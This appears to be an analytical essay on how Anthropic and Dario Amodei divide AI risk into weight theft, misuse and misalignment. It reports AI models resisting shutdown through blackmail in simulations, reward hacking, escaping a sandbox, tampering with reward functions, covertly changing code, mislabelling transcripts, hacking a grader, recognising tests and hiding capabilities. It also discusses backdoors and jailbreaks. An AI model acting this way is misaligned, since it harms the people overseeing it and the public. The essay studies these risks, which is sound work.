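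Anthropic rates the risk as low. It thinks that inserting a capable backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions) without detection would be difficult, and that insiders are unlikely to want a catastrophe because they act in their own interest. The argument from self-interest is weak, because a model secretly loyal to one person could serve that person very well, and someone seeking power can cause a catastrophe without wanting one.

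The policy's row on automated research covers the case twice. Anthropic asks for an argument that models "have not been deliberately or inadvertently trained with dangerous goals", and its requirement about malicious insiders covers unauthorised changes they might make to models.

A company that looked only for misuse would watch for people making harmful requests. It might find none after the employee left, even though the model still had its hidden goal. Looking only for theft would also fail, because nobody has to steal the weights. When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 Security Standard in May 2025, its arguments addressed people stealing weights, not altering them.

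The company has since worked on tampering. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of past Roadmap targets, it worried that sophisticated attackers might modify trained models to sabotage its work or "co-opt our models into serving their own goals". It built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. This check should help expose an altered copy, but it cannot show that the official weights were sound.

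Alignment researchers can look for the hidden goal, but Anthropic's usual reasoning is less reliable here. Anthropic bases part of its confidence in a new model on how earlier models it trained in similar ways behaved, and that comparison no longer holds if someone has secretly changed the training.

### A stolen model that acts on its own

Someone may steal a model for profit and then lose control of it. Anthropic raised a version of this scenario in its first policy. The closest wording in the current policy is about people who cause catastrophic harm "via stolen or modified model weights".

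The theft is a security failure and the model's later behaviour is misalignment, but neither assessment fully covers the combination. The August report includes pathways in which a misaligned model undermines research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government, and a stolen copy might do the same to whoever stole it. However, Anthropic's risk estimate relies partly on its own monitoring, which would not extend to the thief's computers. Unless the thief took precautions, nearly all of the harm in the formula would be unmitigated.

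Evidence about the model's dispositions would also go out of date if the thief retrained it. In an experiment unrelated to theft, Anthropic showed that bad training can make a model dangerous without anyone asking for harm. Researchers deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat to earn rewards. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations.

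A careless thief could make the same mistake. If Anthropic counted the case only as theft, it would estimate the harm from the thief's aims and abilities, which is roughly how it decided which attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. A commercial rival looks fairly harmless by that standard, but it could end up with a dangerous system if it trained the stolen model poorly. Counting the case only as misalignment would mean relying on good behaviour that the thief might already have trained away.

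### An AI system as an insider

An insider threat is usually a person with legitimate access who turns against an organisation. In its policy, Anthropic extends the idea to AI, and plans to look for concerning behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". The Roadmap has nearly the same wording. This makes sense because Claude agents already write code inside the company.

Some of the evidence that models might act like malicious insiders comes from simulations. Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* covered models from across the industry, including Claude. In some scenarios, models would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. In a 2026 follow-up, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described four further failures by frontier models acting as autonomous agents: covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence later outcomes,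 and coaching whistleblowers. These scenarios show that the models were capable of such behaviour, but not how often it would happen in real work.

The fraud case also fits two categories. The user is deliberately misusing the model, but the researchers count the model's help as an alignment failure, presumably because a well-aligned model would have refused. Covertly changing code is closer to sabotage in the policy's sense.

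Treating models as insiders lets a company use familiar precautions, such as limited permissions, a second approval for sensitive actions, and thorough records. These can still work if the company has misjudged a model's character. They also help when it is unclear at first whether an employee or the employee's AI agent took an action. A company that relied on alignment research alone would lack this protection.

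But a model differs from an employee in ways that matter for security. The threat of dismissal or prosecution may not deter it. Many copies may share the same flaw, so approval by another copy is a weaker check than approval by an independent person. However, researchers can examine a model's internal workings and retrain it, which no employer can do with its staff. Anthropic also wants AI systems to analyse the records of what insiders do, so it has to establish that those systems are trustworthy, which access controls cannot do.

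## What Anthropic's leaders and staff say, and the case for and against separation

Dario Amodei categorizes AI risks differently from Anthropic's policy. He listed the main risks of AI in Senate testimony in 2023 and in three essays in 2026, and none of those lists has a separate entry for weight theft. He mostly writes about protecting weights as a way to prevent other harms.

### Amodei's lists

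In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted AI risks for a US Senate subcommittee by when he expected them to arrive. He testified on 25 July 2023, the day Anthropic published its security recommendations. He described bias, privacy and misinformation as short-term risks, large-scale misuse, especially in biology, as two to three years away, and loss of control over autonomous systems as a long-term risk. He wanted the senators to concentrate on misuse. He thought long-term risks were too abstract to approach directly through policy, and that it might be best to treat nearer dangers as practice for them.

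Sorting the risks by date didn't fully separate them. Misuse appears in the long-term group too, because Amodei wrote that highly autonomous systems could also "be misused or simply make catastrophic mistakes". He acknowledged that effects on employment didn't fit neatly into any group.

Amodei listed three ways a bad actor might get hold of a dangerous model even if responsible developers took care: stealing one, building one from scratch, or repurposing an open-source model. His recommendations placed theft under securing the AI supply chain, together with chips and the machines that make them. He proposed a separate testing regime that would prioritize misuse but could also measure whether a system was able to escape control. He thus grouped misuse with loss of control and kept theft separate from both, whereas Anthropic's first scaling policy, two months later, grouped theft with escape.

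He also argued that a secure supply chain would give the United States "breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without losing its lead. If that is right, theft could make misalignment more likely even if the thief never harmed anyone, because a developer with a smaller lead has less time to be careful.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei sorted the risks by who would be responsible. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with a population of 50 million and asked what a national security adviser should worry about. The geniuses might have hostile goals of their own, which he calls autonomy risks. If they follow orders, terrorists might use them to cause destruction. A dictator or a rogue company might control them and use them to seize power. He also listed economic disruption and indirect effects, but called only the first three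 "security risks", meaning risks to national security, which is much broader than protecting computers.

Amodei distinguished between misuse by small and large actors. Among those who might seize power, he worried most about the strongest actors and those closest to AI, because seizing power requires overcoming everyone else. People with little power can still cause destruction, so the danger there comes from the most numerous actors. He argued that the few people skilled enough to release a plague at present seldom want to, but AI could give their abilities to a "disturbed loner" who does.

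He lists the actors who might seize power as the Chinese Communist Party, democracies, other states with large datacentres, and AI companies themselves. The closest he comes to discussing weight theft is a government that expropriates a datacentre on its territory and uses the AI running there. This gap is surprising because his first defence against autocracies is to deny China chips and chip-making tools. A government that stole a finished model would need fewer chips for training, though it would still need many to run the model at scale.

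In September, Amodei (2026) gave a shorter list of risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. To illustrate loss of control, he linked to Anthropic's post on improving its alignment and security efforts. That post also deals with weight theft, so alignment and security overlap in his example.

Cyberattacks were under misuse in this list, but no human was behind the attack that worried Amodei most in the essay. In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage might look the same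 if a criminal had ordered the attack, so whether a case counts as misuse or misalignment depends on whether anyone meant it to happen rather than on the kind of harm.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) came closer to explaining why the categories matter. He wrote that whether people can misuse a system depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them, while whether humans lose control of it depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

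### What the November delays were waiting for

Part 2 also described several decisions in which Anthropic gave something up, and these are a good test of whether the company acts on these divisions. The right-hand column of the table is an interpretation.

| What Anthropic held back | What it wanted to improve | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | Weight security and alignment | Theft and misalignment |
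| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers | Misuse by customers |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Monitoring and controls | Misalignment, and perhaps misuse by staff |
| Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research, for 14 days | Nothing specific | AI speeding up its own development |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large volume of human work. In a single sentence, Amodei said it was delayed primarily to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the sentence on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. No incident had prompted the delay.

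The pause on releases was a separate decision. In the passage Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei gives no length for this pause and says it will last until the company can improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson conflates the two decisions when he reports that Anthropic had put off a release for six weeks.

Anthropic grouped the problems by stage, with theft and misalignment to be addressed before training and misuse before release. This partly follows the 2025 policy, which tied training to security and release to deployment safeguards. The new condition for training is alignment, which under the 2025 policy mattered only at the threshold for automated research.

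The grouping makes sense if a model's stage of development roughly indicates who can reach it. Thieves can steal the weights and the model can misbehave before it has any customers. Amodei's proposed legislation follows a similar pattern. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes his call for companies to assess "alignment, monitoring, and security risks" whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. His list omits misuse, presumably because he expects assessments before commercial release to cover it.

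But the stage a model has reached is only a rough guide. Anthropic had run millions of chats with contractors, who are not customers, without its biological weapons filters. It is also unclear why alignment should delay pretraining, since Amodei describes later training as the stage that steers how a model behaves. One possible reason is that staff may start using a model soon after training, so the methods for aligning and checking it need to be ready by then.

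The delay may not slow AI progress much. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's modelling, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait while AI research was being automated, full automation would arrive about two weeks later. These estimates are a fair criticism of the six-week delay as a way to slow AI down, but they don't measure how much better protected the weights will be when training begins, which was half the delay's stated purpose.

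LessWrong commenter Archimedes asked whether the delay was just a natural gap between training runs. Jacob Young replied that after such a public statement, using the delay as cover to race ahead would be egregious and someone would blow the whistle. That is some reassurance, but it depends on an employee being willing to speak up. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

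### Different adversaries

Amodei's essays argue more for separate categories than the staff statements do. Jason Clinton and Holden Karnofsky discussed which thieves the security commitments covered, and Sam Bowman and his co-authors assessed sabotage. None of them explained in those statements why theft, misuse and misalignment should be three separate problems.

The case for separation can be pieced together from Amodei's essays and the way Anthropic organises its work. The adversaries differ, so the tests must differ, so the defences must differ, and so different teams should be responsible. Amodei directly supports the claim that the adversaries differ and provides material for the claims about tests and defences, but the conclusion about teams is an inference.

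He first supposes that the geniuses do whatever people want, and asks what danger remains. They won't turn on humanity, but they become "a country of mercenaries" whom a terrorist could hire. A developer could therefore make a model completely obedient and still face a catastrophe. This is a good argument for treating misuse and misalignment as different problems, and also shows why Anthropic can't define alignment as obedience alone.

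Separation works less well for theft. A thief and a customer may want the same weapon, and both Amodei's testimony and Karnofsky's defence of the policy treated theft mainly as a route to misuse. On this view, a company that lists theft separately from misuse may count the same danger twice.

The best reply is that some thieves would never have made a harmful request as customers. Ryan Greenblatt worried that a rival developer might use stolen weights to speed up its research. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thought American companies had made it much harder for Chinese ones to learn from their models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. That strengthened the case for stopping them from stealing the weights instead. A misuse classifier does little against either kind of thief, because ordinary AI research doesn't look like a request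 for a weapon.

Misuse and misalignment are also harder to separate than the mercenary example suggests. Amodei asks whether terrorists could "use or manipulate" some of the geniuses. A model that a stranger can manipulate into helping with mass murder has flawed dispositions, even though the stranger supplies the intention. A jailbreak is therefore a person's attack that exploits a weakness in the model. Knowing who intended the harm helps in deciding whom to investigate afterwards, but not in deciding whether the developer should strengthen the filter or retrain the model.

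### Different tests

Developers already use red teaming to test for misuse, and they can test their defenses against theft in much the same way. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Amodei wants auditors to simulate cyberattacks to test how well companies protect their weights.

Testing for misalignment is harder than testing for misuse or theft because the possible adversary is the model being tested, and it may notice the test. Amodei writes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's alignment evaluations as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal beliefs so that it no longer thought it was being evaluated, it behaved in a more misaligned way. A hacker hired to test the company's defences has no comparable reason to hold back. This is a strong reason not to treat good results on misuse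 or theft as evidence of alignment.

But tests for other risks may depend on the model being honest. Amodei hopes that interpretability will help reveal whether a model is "hiding its true capabilities". A model that can do that might deliberately fail a test of whether it can help make a weapon, and the developer would then give it weaker safeguards than it needs. Misalignment would have made the result wrong, even though no one had misused the model. Separate tests are still worthwhile, but a developer has to establish that the model is really trying before relying on a low score.

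Security tests have the same weakness if AI systems help to run them, as Anthropic recognises in its policy on automated research. The teams can run different tests, but they can't treat the results as independent.

### Shared defences and conflicting ones

Amodei's proposed defences against autonomy risks are better training, interpretability, monitoring with public disclosure, and coordination through industry and law. To defend against biological attacks, he wants guardrails on models, government rules, and protection such as air purification and faster vaccines. To defend against autocracies, he wants export controls, stronger democracies, and limits on what governments and AI companies may do. Defences such as vaccines and interpretability tools are clearly different, which supports treating the risks separately.

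The measures inside an AI company overlap much more. Claude's constitution is a defence against misalignment, but it also forbids Claude from helping with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Interpretability researchers look for deception, and Anthropic has also used their techniques to improve its safeguards. Amodei also lists transparency laws among his defences against both autonomy risks and bioterrorism.

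Using the same defence against more than one threat isn't necessarily a problem, provided the company knows when that defence will fail. Amodei concedes that "all models can be jailbroken", but a user who jailbreaks the model still has to get past the classifier, while someone who steals the weights does not. Considering the threats separately makes it easier to see which defences would remain in each case.

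One can also draw a commercial argument for separation from Amodei's essay, though he doesn't make it himself. He says research on steering models can have some commercial benefits, presumably because customers want models that do as they ask. But biological classifiers make up close to 5% of the total cost of running some models, and he fears competitors could save money by removing them. A company has its own reasons to protect valuable weights, but it may not spend enough to stop a spy agency from stealing them. If a single safety budget covered all three, the work that customers pay for could crowd out the rest.

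A harder problem for separation is that reducing one risk can increase another, so someone has to weigh the categories against each other. Amodei sees a "genuine tension" between taking time to make AI safe and staying ahead of authoritarian countries, and he warns that overreacting to AI-driven terrorism could lead to a surveillance state. A team responsible only for misuse might sensibly ask for much more monitoring of users without having to consider who could abuse the records.

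Lifland favours a remedy that depends less on sorting the risks. He would rather cap the computing power used for AI research than block models that reach certain capabilities "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". According to Johnson, Amodei is open to both but prefers blocking models, because it gives companies an incentive to build safer technology. Lifland agrees that governments should be able to block a model, but thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgements.

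Their disagreement matters because Amodei's approach requires somebody to judge whether alignment and security have each improved enough. A cap would slow research whether the main danger is theft, terrorism or the model itself. If the assessments are as weak as Lifland says, clear categories may give a false impression of precision. But a cap wouldn't make existing weights harder to steal or stop a customer from misusing a model already on sale, so developers would still need specific defences.

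### Different teams, and harms without an owner

Specialist defences naturally lead to specialist teams, since an expert in network intrusions may know little about how training shapes a model's character. Anthropic's choice of outside evaluators fits this reasoning. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to METR, the consulting firm Accenture, and SecureBio, which works on biological threats.

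However, the specialisms may be less separate than the team names suggest. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens. If engineers can move from making models more capable to any of these four fields, they can probably move between the fields too. Monitoring is also hard to assign to one team, because its records are useful against misalignment, misuse and weight theft.

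Embedded evaluators could help with cases that don't clearly belong to one team. In the September essay, Amodei gives them the job of verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and assessing the training process as well as finished models. An evaluator who can follow an incident across departments may notice that each thought the other was handling it. This works only if the evaluators' own specialties don't leave the same gaps.

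Misalignment, misuse and theft don't cover every risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that people could become addicted to AI, or let it direct their lives so closely that they lose their freedom. He thinks this could happen through ordinary business incentives and "nominally consensual transactions", even if the user intends no harm, the weights are secure and the model does what its developer trained it to do. He suggests improving Claude's constitution so that models act in their users' long-term interests, which would make this partly an alignment problem. But that assumes the company wants to make its product less addictive despite those business incentives.

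The use of AI to seize power is a more serious omission. Amodei says people should worry about it "likely substantially more" than about destruction by individuals and small groups, yet Anthropic's August Risk Report did not give it a separate heading among the threats. A government with its own models doesn't need to steal any, and no outside company's classifier blocks its requests. Amodei includes AI companies among the possible culprits and admits this is awkward for the head of one to say. A company's safeguards teams can refuse a terrorist's request much more easily than an instruction from their own chief executive, which is why Amodei wants outsiders to watch companies like his.
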